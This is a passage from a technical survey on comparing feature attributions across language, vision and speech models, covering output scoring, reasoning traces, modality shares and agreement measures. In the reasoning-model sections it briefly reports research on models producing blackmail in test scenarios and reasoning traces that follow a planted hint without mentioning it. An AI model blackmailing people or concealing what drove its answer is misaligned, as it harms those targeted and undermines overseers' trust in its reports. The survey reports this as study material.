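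The target can also come from outside the models. In *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain*, Rahimi, Daliri and Yaghoobzadeh (2025) computed attributions for GPT-2, Llama 2 and Phi-2 on stories that people had listened to in a brain scanner. For each stretch of text, the target was the next word of the story, regardless of what the model would have predicted.

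With more than two options, the auditor also has to decide what to compare the target with. Removing a word may shift probability from the second level of urgency to the third without changing the log-odds of "immediate" against all other options. The log-ratio of those two levels, $\ln p_a - \ln p_b$, would show the shift.

### One answer, different numbers of tokens

Language models produce their answers token by token, so the differences between tokenisers return on the output side. "Hypotension" (low blood pressure) may be one token for one model and three for another. The log-probability of an answer $y$ with $\ell$ tokens is the sum

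$$\ln p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \ln p(y_t \mid x_S, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, use this sum as the target for both short answers and long explanations. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, divide it by $\ell$ to correct for the length of the output. Rahimi and colleagues score only the first subword of the target.

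To see how these choices affect a comparison, take two models that read a note mentioning "low blood pressure". Both give "hypotension" a probability of 0.90 and "hypertension" (high blood pressure) 0.05. Without the word "low", the probabilities are 0.45 and 0.50. One tokeniser keeps each answer whole. The other splits "hypotension" into "hyp", "ot" and "ension", and also starts "hypertension" with "hyp". The leave-one-out scores for "low" are:

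| Score | Answer is one token | Answer is three tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Summed log-probability | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Length-averaged log-probability | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Log-probability of the first token | 0.69 | 0 |

The models respond identically, but only the sum shows this. Averaging divides the second model's score by three. If only the first token is scored, "low" seems to have no effect on that model, because the probability of "hyp" is 0.95 with or without it.

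Averaging is reasonable for comparing answers of different lengths within one model. For comparisons between models, the auditor can divide by the number of characters, which is the same for all of them. Scoring the first token is safe only if no competing answer starts with the same token, and the auditor has to check this for every tokeniser.

A tokeniser may produce a first token that contains no letters. When the first subword was an empty string in Llama 2 or Phi-2, Rahimi and colleagues used the second one. A model that has written "immediate" may also extend it to "immediately", so the score should include the marker or punctuation that ends the answer.

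Summing token scores is exact for output tokens, although it distorts attributions for input tokens. The log-probability of an answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so by linearity its Shapley values are the sums of the Shapley values for those tokens. An auditor can therefore group output tokens into words and compare, for example, how strongly "low" affects the word "hypotension" in each model's version of a longer answer.

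Raw logits, which Rahimi and colleagues used for their gradient-based methods, do not provide a shared scale. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a single logit has no common zero point across models, or even across coalitions.

Some APIs return log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens. Monteiro Paes and colleagues point out that removing parts of the input can make the original answer so unlikely that its tokens drop off this list. The auditor then knows only that each missing token was less likely than the last one listed. This affects models unequally if one provider lists more tokens than another. Access to log-probabilities varies by provider and model and can change, so an audit should state the date on which each API returned them.

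### What shares repair and what they discard

Dividing each attribution by the total turns it into a share. For models A and B above, this removes the effect of confidence on log-odds attributions, since 4 and 2 become the same shares as 2 and 1. It also removes the factor that length-averaging introduces. But shares only correct for a constant factor, so they cannot undo the effect of the ceiling on probabilities.

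Shares also discard the size of the response. A model with log-odds of $0.02u_1 + 0.01u_2$ has the same shares as models A and B, but its output barely depends on the input, since its probability of "yes" stays between 0.500 and 0.508. If the scores are random, even a model whose output doesn't depend on the input at all will have shares, and they will be noise.

Dividing attributions by their sum also causes problems when some are negative. In the "not good" example, the Shapley values were −2.5 for "not" and 0.5 for "good". Dividing by their sum, −2, gives 1.25 and −0.25, which reverses both signs. If the positive and negative values nearly cancel, the sum is close to zero and the shares become very large. It is better to divide by the sum of the absolute values, which gives −0.83 and 0.17, and to report that sum so that readers can tell whether two models with similar shares also respond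 to the input with similar strength.

### Scores for models that return only text

If a model returns only text, the auditor can measure how much its answer changes when units are removed from the prompt. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) compares the answer to each partial prompt with the answer to the complete prompt. It represents both answers as TF-IDF vectors, which are word frequencies weighted towards rare words, and uses their cosine similarity as the score. A unit's attribution is the average score when it is present minus the average score when it is absent.

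If the auditor evaluates all coalitions, this difference is the Banzhaf value, not the Shapley value. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, and the two values can differ when there are more than two units. The paper's main test was whether random words inserted into prompts received lower importance than the original words. The gap was 0.033 for TokenSHAP, 0.019 when Llama 3 rated the words directly, and 0.017 for random scores. TokenSHAP did best, but its gap was only about twice the gap for random scores.

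Similarity is also a poor common scale because it depends on how much a model writes. Suppose removing a word from the prompt changes two models' verdicts from "immediate" to "routine". One model answers with the verdict alone, so its similarity falls from 1 to 0. The other gives the verdict in a sentence of ten different words, and the other nine stay the same. If all words have equal weight, its similarity falls only to 0.9, a tenth of the first model's drop. Horovicz and Goldshmidt normalise the attributions to make models comparable, but this cannot distinguish a wordy model from one that barely responds to the prompt. Word overlap also misses meaning, since adding "not" to a long answer can reverse its meaning but hardly changes the overlap.

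Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested several alternative scalarizers, their term for functions that turn text into a number, in their framework, MExGen. One compares embeddings of the original and new answers, and another, BERTScore, matches the answers' tokens by meaning in context. BARTScore measures how likely a second language model is to write the original answer after reading the new one. The last kind uses a model trained on logical inference to assess whether one answer follows from the other.

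The choice of scalarizer affected the attributions, by amounts that varied with the model and task. The rank correlation between attributions from BERTScore and from a variant of BARTScore was 0.75 for one model that summarised news and 0.83 for another that answered questions. Attributions based on log-probabilities clearly differed from all the text-based ones. They also performed best when Monteiro Paes and colleagues removed the top-ranked text and measured the effect with other scalarizers, so the researchers recommend log-probabilities where they are available. However, 88 machine-learning practitioners who compared explanations of summaries judged the BERTScore versions more faithful. The participants could not see what the model had depended on, so their judgments are evidence about which explanations look convincing.

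If only one of two models returns log-probabilities, the auditor should use a text-based score for both. With a different score for each model, the auditor couldn't tell whether a difference in attributions came from the models or from the scores. The auditor can still use the log-probabilities to check how far the text-based score distorts the attributions of the model that returns them.

For answers with a clear verdict, a judge model can assign each answer to a category, regardless of its wording. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used one to decide whether responses in a test scenario amounted to blackmail. The judge should not be one of the models under comparison, and the auditor should check a sample of its decisions by hand.

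The frequency of a verdict over repeated samples then estimates its probability. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) used 100 generations per query and condition, or 15,000 in the baseline alone for 50 queries and three models. With 100 samples per coalition and a true probability near 0.5, the standard error is 0.05 for one coalition and about 0.07 for the difference between two. A verdict that occurs in none or all of the samples has no finite log-odds, so the auditor has to use probabilities or add a small number, such as one half, to the counts of samples with and without the verdict.

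Sampling temperature, a setting that makes the output more or less random, also changes the scale. When a model chooses between two single-token answers, sampling at temperature $T$ divides the log-odds by $T$. Model B at a temperature of 0.5 would therefore give each answer as often as model A does at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0, a model always gives its most likely answer, so the score becomes a yes-or-no decision.

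### Shapley values when the output is random

The usual guarantees of the Shapley value assume that each coalition has one fixed score. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, examined which of three of its four properties still hold when a language model can return a different answer each time: efficiency (the values add up to the total), symmetry (interchangeable units get equal values) and the null-player property (a unit with no effect gets zero).

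| Implementation | Efficiency | Symmetry | Null player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, new answer at every use | No | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value, stored answers | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley value in a sliding window | No | No | Yes |
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes |

Efficiency fails because each intermediate coalition's score is used in several units' calculations, and it cancels out of the total only if it is the same each time. In the "not good" example, the score of "good" alone enters the value of "good" with a weight of ½ and the value of "not" with a weight of −½. If the model is run twice and the scores are 0.7 and 0.5, the total is off by 0.1. Storing the first score and reusing it restores the cancellation and reduces the number of model runs from the order of $n2^n$ to $2^n$.

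The sliding-window version calculates Shapley values only among a few neighbouring units and keeps all the others in the input. This saves runs but treats units differently according to their position. In the paper's counterexample with four units, $\{a, b\}$ and $\{b, c\}$ score 1, the complete set scores 2, and everything else scores 0. The units $a$ and $c$ are interchangeable, but with windows of two they receive 1 and 0.75, because $c$ belongs to two windows and $a$ to only one. (The paper gives ½ and ¼, since its calculation leaves out the units outside the window, but symmetry fails either way.)

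Naudot and colleagues describe symmetry and the null-player property as conditional on what the auditor observes, so the "yes" entries for them are weaker guarantees than they appear. Even if a word has no effect on the probabilities of a model's answers, the answers sampled with and without it will usually differ slightly, which gives the word a nonzero value. Storing answers doesn't prevent this, because the coalitions with and without the word are still sampled separately. The attributions add up exactly to a total, but that total includes random variation from sampling.

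Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise. It also restores efficiency if the auditor stores each average and reuses it, but not if the auditor draws new answers at every use. Naudot and colleagues also warn that stored answers can make a model look less random than it is in use, so the auditor should report the spread of the answers.

Their small experiment illustrates the trade-off. They gave gpt-4.1-mini lists of four to ten symptoms, asked for the likely disease, and scored each answer by its similarity to the answer for the full list. Attributions from stored answers were consistently close to those from new answers, while leave-one-out scores fluctuated more. Because the reference was itself random and they tested only one model, the results do not show how the methods would affect a comparison between models.

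### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. When the auditor removes a word from the input, the model may write a different trace, and the answer can change for that reason. If $r$ is a trace and $a$ the answer, the probability of the answer is

$$p(a \mid x_S) = \sum_r p(r \mid x_S)\, p(a \mid x_S, r).$$

The auditor can have the model write new reasoning for each coalition, which estimates this whole sum by sampling. Alternatively, the auditor can insert the same stored trace $r^*$ for every coalition and score $p(a \mid x_S, r^*)$, which measures only the input's effect with the reasoning held fixed.

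Take two models that both lower the log-odds of "immediate" by 3 when "low" disappears from "low blood pressure". One copies the finding into its reasoning and answers from there. The other doesn't mention it in its reasoning and returns to the note at the end. The leave-one-out scores for "low" are:

| Reasoning | Finding copied into the trace | Finding read from the note |
|---|---|---|
| Written anew | 3 | 3 |
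| Held fixed | 0 | 3 |

When its reasoning is held fixed, the first model appears not to depend on "low" at all. Mediation analysis, a statistical method for separating the ways a cause can act, makes the same distinction. According to *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), the effect of a treatment with the intermediate variable held fixed is a controlled direct effect, which excludes any effect the treatment has by changing that variable.

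Macar and colleagues found such an indirect effect in DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B. They gave it multiple-choice questions with a hint at a wrong answer, such as a professor's opinion, and selected 40 questions on which the hint worked. For each, they took a reasoning trace that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, inserted the first part of the trace and let the model continue 100 times. The model generally chose the hinted answer more often when they inserted more of the trace. An auditor who held the whole trace fixed would thus underestimate the hint's influence.

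Models can rank in opposite orders on the two kinds of effect. Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, measured how much accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell when they changed either the problem or the reasoning and kept the other fixed. Changing the problem lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 1 percentage point and GPT-4's by 30. Changing the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's by 56 points and GPT-4's by 21. Both models are old, but the reversal shows why an audit has to state what it did with the reasoning.

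Another option is to score the stored reasoning together with the answer. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding up the log-probabilities of the reasoning, the answer and the end marker while masking words in the prompt. Its attribution method needs access to the model's internals, but the score requires only log-probabilities for a supplied text. The score includes any drop in the likelihood of the stored reasoning when a word is missing. However, the reasoning usually has many more tokens than the answer, so much of the score can reflect how the reasoning is worded. Each model also has its own stored reasoning, so the models no longer share a target.

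In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) treat the steps of a given trace as the units and measure their effect on the probability of later steps. They report notable differences between four reasoning models. But each model generates its own steps, so the models don't share these units.

Giving all models the same trace would not solve this. In their blackmail scenarios, Macar and colleagues found that sentences inserted into a model's reasoning had little effect on the outcome when they were written by hand or by another model, but much larger effects when the model itself had produced them at that point. So a shared trace would probably have less influence on a model that would not have written it.

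Letting each model reason anew is thus better for comparing how models depend on the input, but it takes many runs. With seven words and 100 samples per coalition, exact Shapley values take 12,800 runs per input and model, and leave-one-out scores take 800. If the API returns log-probabilities for the answer, the auditor can average $p(a \mid x_S, r)$ over the sampled traces instead of counting answers. This estimates the same probability with less noise, so it needs fewer runs.

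## Comparing how much models rely on each modality

Attributions for single words and image regions are too detailed for some decisions. A hospital choosing between two models that read both X-rays and doctors' notes may first want to know whether each model uses the X-ray at all or relies mostly on the notes. Researchers often summarise this reliance with a modality share, the fraction of a model's total absolute attribution that falls on one kind of input.

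### MM-SHAP

Parcalabescu and Frank (2022), in *MM-SHAP*, introduced a version of the modality share that several later studies adopted. It applies to models that receive a picture and a text, and has four steps:

1. Make every text token and every image patch a unit. A longer text gets more and smaller patches, so that both modalities have similar numbers of units.
2. Estimate the Shapley values of all units together from randomly chosen coalitions, $2n+1$ of them for $n$ units. A mask marker replaces each missing text token, and each missing patch becomes black.
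3. Add up the absolute Shapley values of the text units, and separately those of the image units.
4. Divide the text total by the sum of both totals.

In symbols, with $T$ for the text units and $I$ for the image units,

$$\Phi_T = \sum_{j \in T} |\phi_j|, \qquad \Phi_I = \sum_{j \in I} |\phi_j|, \qquad \text{text share} = \frac{\Phi_T}{\Phi_T + \Phi_I}.$$

Parcalabescu and Frank take absolute values because they want to know whether a unit is active, whichever way it moves the output.

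The units are not fully shared between models. The text units are each model's own tokens, and the number of tokens determines the patch size, so the same picture can be divided into different patches for two models with different tokenisers.

The study covered LXMERT, CLIP and four versions of ALBEF, each fine-tuned for a different task. One of its benchmarks, VALSE, pairs pictures with correct captions and with "foils", captions with a phrase changed so that it no longer fits the picture. The average text share for correct captions was 42% for LXMERT, 51% for CLIP and between 56% and 62% for the ALBEF versions. The ALBEF versions offer the fairest comparison because they share an architecture. The version fine-tuned to locate objects had a text share of 56.0%, and the one fine-tuned to answer questions about pictures had 62.4%. The question-answering version could no longer judge captions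 and labelled every one as wrong. Parcalabescu and Frank see it as an advantage that their measure still works for such a model, because it depends on the model's probabilities and not on its accuracy.

### The extension to decoders

Parcalabescu and Frank call these six models encoders, here meaning whole models that read the complete input and typically return a score. Decoders, which include current chat models, write their answers token by token, so a unit has a separate Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ for each output token $t$. In *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2024), the same researchers first divide each value by the total for that output token, and then average over all $L$ output tokens:

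$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}, \qquad \phi_j = \frac{1}{L} \sum_t r_j^t$$

They then add up absolute values and compute the text share as before.

The division gives each output token equal weight. The average keeps the signs, so a unit's effects on different output tokens can cancel. Suppose an answer has two tokens. The text contributes 0.6 to each, and the picture contributes 0.4 to the first and −0.4 to the second. The averages are 0.6 for the text and 0 for the picture, so the text share is 100%. Taking absolute values before averaging would give a text share of 60%.

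They tested four decoders with 7 billion parameters each, on 100 examples per dataset. The table compares the decoders' text shares with the encoders', in per cent. VQA is a set of questions about pictures. The VALSE figures are averages.

| Model | Type | VQA | VALSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LXMERT | Encoder | 51.5 | 41.9 |
| CLIP | Encoder | Not tested | 50.7 |
| ALBEF, fine-tuned on VQA | Encoder | 66.7 | 62.4 |
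| BakLLaVA | Decoder | 87 | 88 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral | Decoder | 97 | 96 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-Vicuna | Decoder | 89 | 91 |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | Decoder | 85 | 87 |

Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that decoders rely heavily on text, whereas encoders are more balanced. The gap is large, and a model built around a language model could plausibly depend more on text. But the decoders and encoders also differed in other ways, so model type may not explain the whole gap.

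Most examples had 16 image patches for the encoders and 36 for the decoders, because the decoders' prompts made the text longer. On VALSE, an encoder received one caption at a time, while a decoder received a question, two captions labelled A and B, and the start of an answer, which it had to continue with a letter. The words that ask for a letter count as text, and they can have a large effect on the probability of "A" even in a model that makes full use of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the decoder can also compare the two captions and choose the more plausible one without the image. They leave open whether the decoders' high text shares come from their training and architecture or from language clues in the tasks.

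Comparing two conditions within one decoder avoids some of these problems, because the model and the picture stay the same. When the decoders explained their answers instead of just giving them, the text share on VQA fell from 87% to 63% for BakLLaVA, but only from 85% to 83% for mPLUG-Owl3. But explanations are longer than answers, so positive and negative effects can cancel across more output tokens, which could raise or lower the share.

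The paper also reports that the text share increased on GQA balanced, a version of the GQA question set with weaker language clues. But its results table shows that the share fell for three of the four models (from 90% to 86% for BakLLaVA, for example) and didn't change for the fourth.

### How the number of units moves the share

Suppose a question is a single text unit, the image has $m$ patches, and a model gives the right answer only if it has the question and every patch. The score is then 1 for the complete input and 0 for every other coalition, so the dividend formula gives all $m+1$ units equal credit. The image's share is $m/(m+1)$, which is 94% for 16 patches and 97% for 36.

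Now suppose the question is whether the photograph is in colour, and any one patch is enough to answer it. If the question is added first, the next patch gets the credit. In every other order, at least one patch is already present when the question is added, so the question gets the credit. The question therefore receives $m/(m+1)$ of the credit, and the image share is only 6% for 16 patches and 3% for 36.

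| The answer requires the question and | 16 patches | 36 patches | Picture as one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| every patch | 94% | 97% | 50% |
| any one patch | 6% | 3% | 50% |

In either case, the model needs both the picture and the question to answer. But the image share ranges from 3% to 97%, depending on whether the patches complement each other or contain the same information.

Going from 16 to 36 patches changes the share by only three points in these examples, so the number of patches alone probably doesn't explain the gap between encoders and decoders. But the share can be misleading even when the numbers of text and image units match, as they do in MM-SHAP. If a question has 16 tokens that are all necessary, and any one of 16 patches is enough, the image gets credit only in orderings that add every text token before the first patch. Such orderings are so rare that the image share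 is practically zero, even though the model cannot answer without the image.

Taking absolute values is another reason the image share depends on the number of units. Suppose two patches contribute +0.3 and −0.2, and their effects are additive. As separate units, they add 0.5 to the image total. If a coarser grid merges them into one patch, they add 0.1. With a text total of 0.5 and no other patches, the image share is 50% for the finer grid and 17% for the coarser one.

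Sampling error can have a similar effect. If 36 patches have no influence on the output, but the estimate for each is off by 0.01 in either direction, their absolute values add up to 0.36. With a text total of 1, this would give an irrelevant picture a share of 26%. Signed errors average out over a dataset, but their absolute values do not, because they are never negative. Parcalabescu and Frank's argument that such fluctuations average out therefore does not hold here. Sampling more coalitions for each picture reduces the error.

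An auditor can check how much the choice of units affects the result by computing one model's shares with several patch sizes, keeping the prompt and score the same. If two models' shares differ by less than either model's shares change between patch sizes, the auditor cannot say which model relies more on the picture.

### One player per modality

The number of patches stops mattering if the whole picture is one unit and the whole text is another. There are then only four coalitions, and the picture's exact Shapley value is

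$$\phi_I = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I) - v(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[v(I \cup T) - v(T)\big].$$

It averages the effects of adding the picture to an empty input and to the text. In both examples in the table, the picture and the question get 1/2 each. The calculation takes only four runs per input.

In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) use these two-player values to correct rankings that contain both words and image patches, because they found that words tend to outrank patches. In one example, a model correctly counted two dogs in a photograph, but two existing attribution methods ranked no image patch in their top ten units, which included option letters and punctuation. The paper's method, VTRACE, computes scores for all units from the model's internals, then multiplies the patch scores by a constant so that the ratio of the image total to the text total matches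 the ratio of the two-player values.

To test the rankings, they removed the highest-ranked units first and measured how quickly the likelihood of the model's original response fell. They also restored units in the same order and measured how quickly it recovered. On Qwen3-VL-8B, the rescaling lowered the average deletion score from 0.200 to 0.187, where lower is better, and raised the insertion score from 0.602 to 0.610. These gains are small, and most of VTRACE's advantage came from other parts of the method. But an auditor can compute the two-player values for any model that returns the log-probability of a stored response.

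Treating each modality as one player does not show which part of the picture mattered. It also lets opposing effects cancel, so a picture with strong evidence both for and against an answer can seem unimportant. In the example with contributions of +0.3 and −0.2, the picture as a whole gets 0.1. If the picture lowers the score overall, its share can become negative, which is the usual problem with shares of signed values.

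The coalitions are also extreme, since half of the picture's value comes from adding it to an input with no text, not even a question. The auditor can instead treat the question as fixed context and remove only the rest of the text, such as the doctor's notes in the hospital example. The picture then gets all the credit for its interaction with the question.

The Owen value can restore the detail by treating the modalities as groups and the patches and words as their members. The auditor has to keep the signs when adding up the patch scores, since taking absolute values would make the total depend on the number of patches again.

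### Dr. SHAP-AV: six speech recognisers in noise

Speech recognition from sound and lip movements is well suited to testing modality shares, because researchers can make one modality less useful by adding noise. Cappellazzo and colleagues did this with six models in Dr. SHAP-AV. Llama-AVSR, Llama-SMoP and Omni-AVSR feed sound and video features into a language model. AV-HuBERT, Auto-AVSR and Whisper-Flamingo use a decoder with cross-attention, which lets it weight the features differently for each word it produces.

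Cappellazzo and colleagues used recordings from TED talks (LRS3) and BBC programmes (LRS2). They added babble noise, the sound of many people talking at once, at levels from none to a signal-to-noise ratio of −10 dB. At 0 dB, the speech and the noise are equally strong, and at −10 dB the noise has ten times the power of the speech. They used the log-probability of each output token as the output score and estimated Shapley values from 2,000 coalitions. A second estimation method gave similar results. To get the audio share, they summed absolute Shapley values over all features and output tokens. This prevents a feature's effects on different tokens from cancelling, as they can in the extension of MM-SHAP to decoders, but it gives more weight to tokens with large attributions.

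They also made sure that audio did not have more units than video. In the three models built around a language model, both modalities already have 12.5 features per second. Whisper-Flamingo has 50 audio features and 25 video features per second, so the researchers always masked two neighbouring audio features together. Each mask then covered 0.04 seconds of audio or video.

On LRS3, most models had audio shares of 63–73% with clean speech and 39–46% at −10 dB. The share fell by 30 to 34 percentage points for Whisper-Flamingo and AV-HuBERT and by 19 to 25 points for the three models built around a language model. Whisper-Flamingo's share fell most between 0 dB and −10 dB, from 66% to 40%, while AV-HuBERT's fell more gradually over the whole range. Auto-AVSR's share stayed at about 57% throughout.

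The researchers had versions of four models for LRS2. The table gives their audio shares in per cent.

| Model | Clean | 0 dB | −5 dB | −10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-AVSR | 65.4 | 62.2 | 52.7 | 46.0 |
| Omni-AVSR | 59.9 | 57.3 | 48.8 | 42.7 |
| Auto-AVSR | 56.5 | 56.3 | 55.9 | 55.3 |
| Whisper-Flamingo | 94.7 | 93.1 | 90.2 | 88.3 |

Whisper-Flamingo's audio share at −10 dB was 88% on LRS2 but 40% on LRS3. Cappellazzo and colleagues suggest that its video encoder, fine-tuned only on LRS3, did not suit LRS2's BBC recordings, and that the smaller LRS2 training set made this worse. They still conclude from the other models' consistent results that the patterns come from each model's architecture and not from the dataset. Whisper-Flamingo is a clear exception, since the same architecture produced very different audio shares and a much smaller response to noise (6 points instead of at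 least 30). The ranking of the models can also change between datasets. Among the models built around a language model, Omni-AVSR had comparatively high audio shares on LRS3, but on LRS2 its share was below Llama-AVSR's at every noise level.

### Changes within a model and differences between models

The finding that most models' audio share falls as noise increases is better supported, because each model's features, masks and speech stay the same while the noise changes. Llama-AVSR and Omni-AVSR also showed this fall on both datasets. Other analyses in the study fit this finding. At a given noise level, the audio share hardly depended on how many errors a model made in a recording. For Omni-AVSR, it was about 45–46% at −10 dB and 60–65% at 2.5 dB, whether the transcription was good or bad. Music and environmental sounds, which caused far fewer errors than babble, also reduced the audio share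 less.

Auto-AVSR's flat profile is informative for the same reason, but its cause is less certain. Cappellazzo and colleagues attribute it to the model combining sound and video with a small network whose weights do not depend on the quality of the input. But when describing where they applied the masks, they say that Auto-AVSR uses a transformer and that AV-HuBERT, one of the models whose share changed the most, uses this kind of small network.

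Differences between models in the size of the audio share are weaker evidence, because the researchers masked features at different points in different architectures. In the models built around a language model, they masked features just before the language model. In AV-HuBERT and Auto-AVSR, they masked them before the two modalities were combined, and in Whisper-Flamingo, just before the decoder. All of these points come after the encoders, so the units can also hold different information in different models.

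The babble noise also came from different collections, NOISEX for Auto-AVSR and the three models built around a language model, and MUSAN for AV-HuBERT and Whisper-Flamingo. The shares of these last two models changed most on LRS3. The researchers found that the kind of noise affects the size of the change, so part of the two models' apparent adaptability may come from the babble recordings. The researchers chose the collections to match the papers that introduced the models, which makes sense for reproducing published results but makes the models harder to compare.

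Cappellazzo and colleagues replace missing features with zeros. They concede that zeros may not represent missing information perfectly, but argue that the trends should reflect real differences in how the models use sound and video, because they used the same replacement in all models and conditions. This argument is reasonable for trends within a model but less convincing for comparing levels of reliance across models, because zeros can disrupt one network more than another, just as black patches disrupted ResNet-50 more than ViT-S. Comparisons among the three models built around a language model are safer than the rest, since these models share the same encoders, are masked at the same point and use the same source of noise.

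The study also tracked how the audio share changed as the models transcribed each recording. With clean speech, it rose from 65% to 71% for Whisper-Flamingo and from 63% to 72% for Omni-AVSR, but changed by less than three percentage points for AV-HuBERT. In all models, early sounds and lip movements mostly affected early words, and later ones affected later words, though noise blurred this pattern. Recording length had no consistent effect. With clean speech, longer recordings had lower audio shares in Whisper-Flamingo and slightly higher ones in Omni-AVSR.

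### When one share rises because the other total falls

Modality shares always sum to one, so a lower audio share does not necessarily mean that the sound has less effect. Suppose the absolute attributions of a speech recogniser add up to 6 for sound and 3 for video when the speech is clean, which is an audio share of 67%. In noise, the share could fall to 40% in either of these ways:

| | Sound | Video | Audio share |
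|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 6 | 3 | 67% |
| Noise, less effect from sound | 2 | 3 | 40% |
| Noise, more effect from video | 6 | 9 | 40% |

In the first case, the model responds less to the sound and uses the lips no more than before. In the second, it compensates by using the lips more. The auditor needs the two totals as well as the share to tell these cases apart.

Comparisons should also report the sign of each modality's total, because absolute attributions don't distinguish speech that helps the model from noise that misleads it. Cappellazzo and colleagues describe audio shares of around 40% at −10 dB as surprisingly high, and take them as evidence of a bias towards sound. But if much of the audio total were negative, the sound would be making the model's words less likely, and the high share would partly measure interference.

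*Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music* (Morais and Fuentes, 2025) applied MM-SHAP to two language models that answer multiple-choice questions about music. MU-LLaMA had an audio share of 0.50 and answered 30% of the questions correctly, while Qwen-Audio had an audio share of 0.23 and answered 44% correctly. The shares suggest that MU-LLaMA relied more on audio, but the signs of the contributions probably matter here. MU-LLaMA's negative audio contributions were as strong as its positive ones, and both add to the absolute total. Qwen-Audio's audio contributions were small but often fell on the relevant part of the recording. For example, when it answered that a piece contained a bell, the positive contributions to the word "bell" were concentrated where the bell sounds.

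The task had a larger effect than the choice of model. When Morais and Fuentes asked Qwen-Audio to describe the recordings instead of answering questions, its audio share rose by 0.50 to 0.73 (the paper prints "0.73%", which must be a typo). The difference between the two models was 0.27. The questions themselves partly explain the low audio share. Morais and Fuentes cite earlier work in which language models that receive no sound did as well on this benchmark as models that do, apparently because two of the four options are easy to rule out from the text.

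They removed sound by silencing stretches of the original recording, which keeps information from leaking between units, as it can when units are removed after an encoder. However, following MM-SHAP, they used as many stretches as there were text tokens, so a longer question divides the same music into shorter pieces. They warn that these pieces may be too short to contain anything meaningful.

### Measuring reliance by the loss of accuracy

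Instead of dividing a total between the modalities, an auditor can measure how much each one matters to a model's accuracy. The Perceptual Score, which Gat, Schwartz and Schwing (2021), in *Perceptual Score*, introduced, replaces one modality with the same modality from a randomly chosen test example. The score is the resulting drop in accuracy:

$$P(\text{image}) = \text{accuracy with the right image} - \text{accuracy with a random image}$$

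LXMERT answered 69.0% of the questions in the VQAv2 set correctly. Accuracy fell to 36.5% with random pictures and to 27.4% with random questions, so the scores are 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. Because the auditor measures each score separately, one can rise without the other falling. The method needs only the model's answers, not their probabilities, and it replaces pictures with other real pictures instead of black patches.

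A more accurate model has more accuracy to lose, so Gat and colleagues also divide the drop in accuracy by the model's original accuracy. This can change which model scores higher. LMH, a model designed to rely less on typical answers, had a lower image score than LXMERT before the division (26.4 against 32.5 points) but a slightly higher one after it (48.6% against 47.2%).

The most striking example is CSS, then the best model on VQA-CP, a dataset meant to stop models from guessing the usual answer to a type of question. The picture barely affected CSS's accuracy on yes-or-no questions. It answered 83.1% of them correctly with the right picture and 82.5% with a random one.

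Scores based on accuracy can miss other kinds of reliance. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that a model may use the picture and still answer incorrectly. If it also answers incorrectly with a random picture, the Perceptual Score for that example is zero. The score also fails when the task is to decide whether a picture and a caption match. If a photograph of a dog has a caption about a cat, a model that compares them correctly will reject the pair. It will usually reject the caption with a random photograph too, so its accuracy stays the same and it appears to ignore the picture. *SHAPE* (2022), which proposes another measure of each modality's contribution, adds that the random replacement sometimes comes from an example with the same correct answer and sometimes from one with a different answer. These two cases change the score in opposite directions, so their effects can cancel out.

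A modality can also have a sizeable share of the attribution but little effect on accuracy. When Cappellazzo and colleagues removed all video features from their speech recognisers, the error rates for clean speech stayed close to those of the complete models, in most of which video had about 27–37% of the absolute attribution. This can happen because Shapley values also count what the video contributes when parts of the sound are missing. The error rate is the relevant measure if the auditor wants to know whether a clinic could switch off the camera, while the share is more relevant to how the model might behave when the sound is incomplete.

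When compared on the same task, the two approaches' results conflict less than they may seem to. Gat and colleagues concluded that LXMERT relies more on text than on images. Parcalabescu and Frank disagree, citing a text share of 41.9%, but they measured that on VALSE, where the model judges captions. On questions about pictures, they measured a text share of 51.5%. Converting Gat and colleagues' two Perceptual Scores into shares gives a text share of 56%.

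## Measuring agreement and separating it from noise and confounding

A single measure of agreement between two models' attributions for the same units is hard to interpret. A correlation of 0.6 may be as high as two training runs of the same model would reach, in which case the comparison has found no difference between the models. It may also be no higher than any two language models would reach, because all of them respond more to "chest pressure" than to "the".

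### What the common measures ignore

Pearson correlation measures how closely two lists of attributions follow a straight line when plotted against each other, and rank correlation does the same for the units' ranks. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, treated as vectors. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the $k$ highest-scoring units in one list that are also among the $k$ highest in the other. The table applies these measures to three invented pairs of models that read the same four words.

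| First model | Second model | Pearson | Rank | Cosine | Top-2 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 2, 1 | 8, 6, 4, 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10, 1, 2, 3 | 10, 3, 2, 1 | 0.92 | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 14, 13, 12, 11 | 11, 12, 13, 14 | −1 | −1 | 0.98 | 0 |

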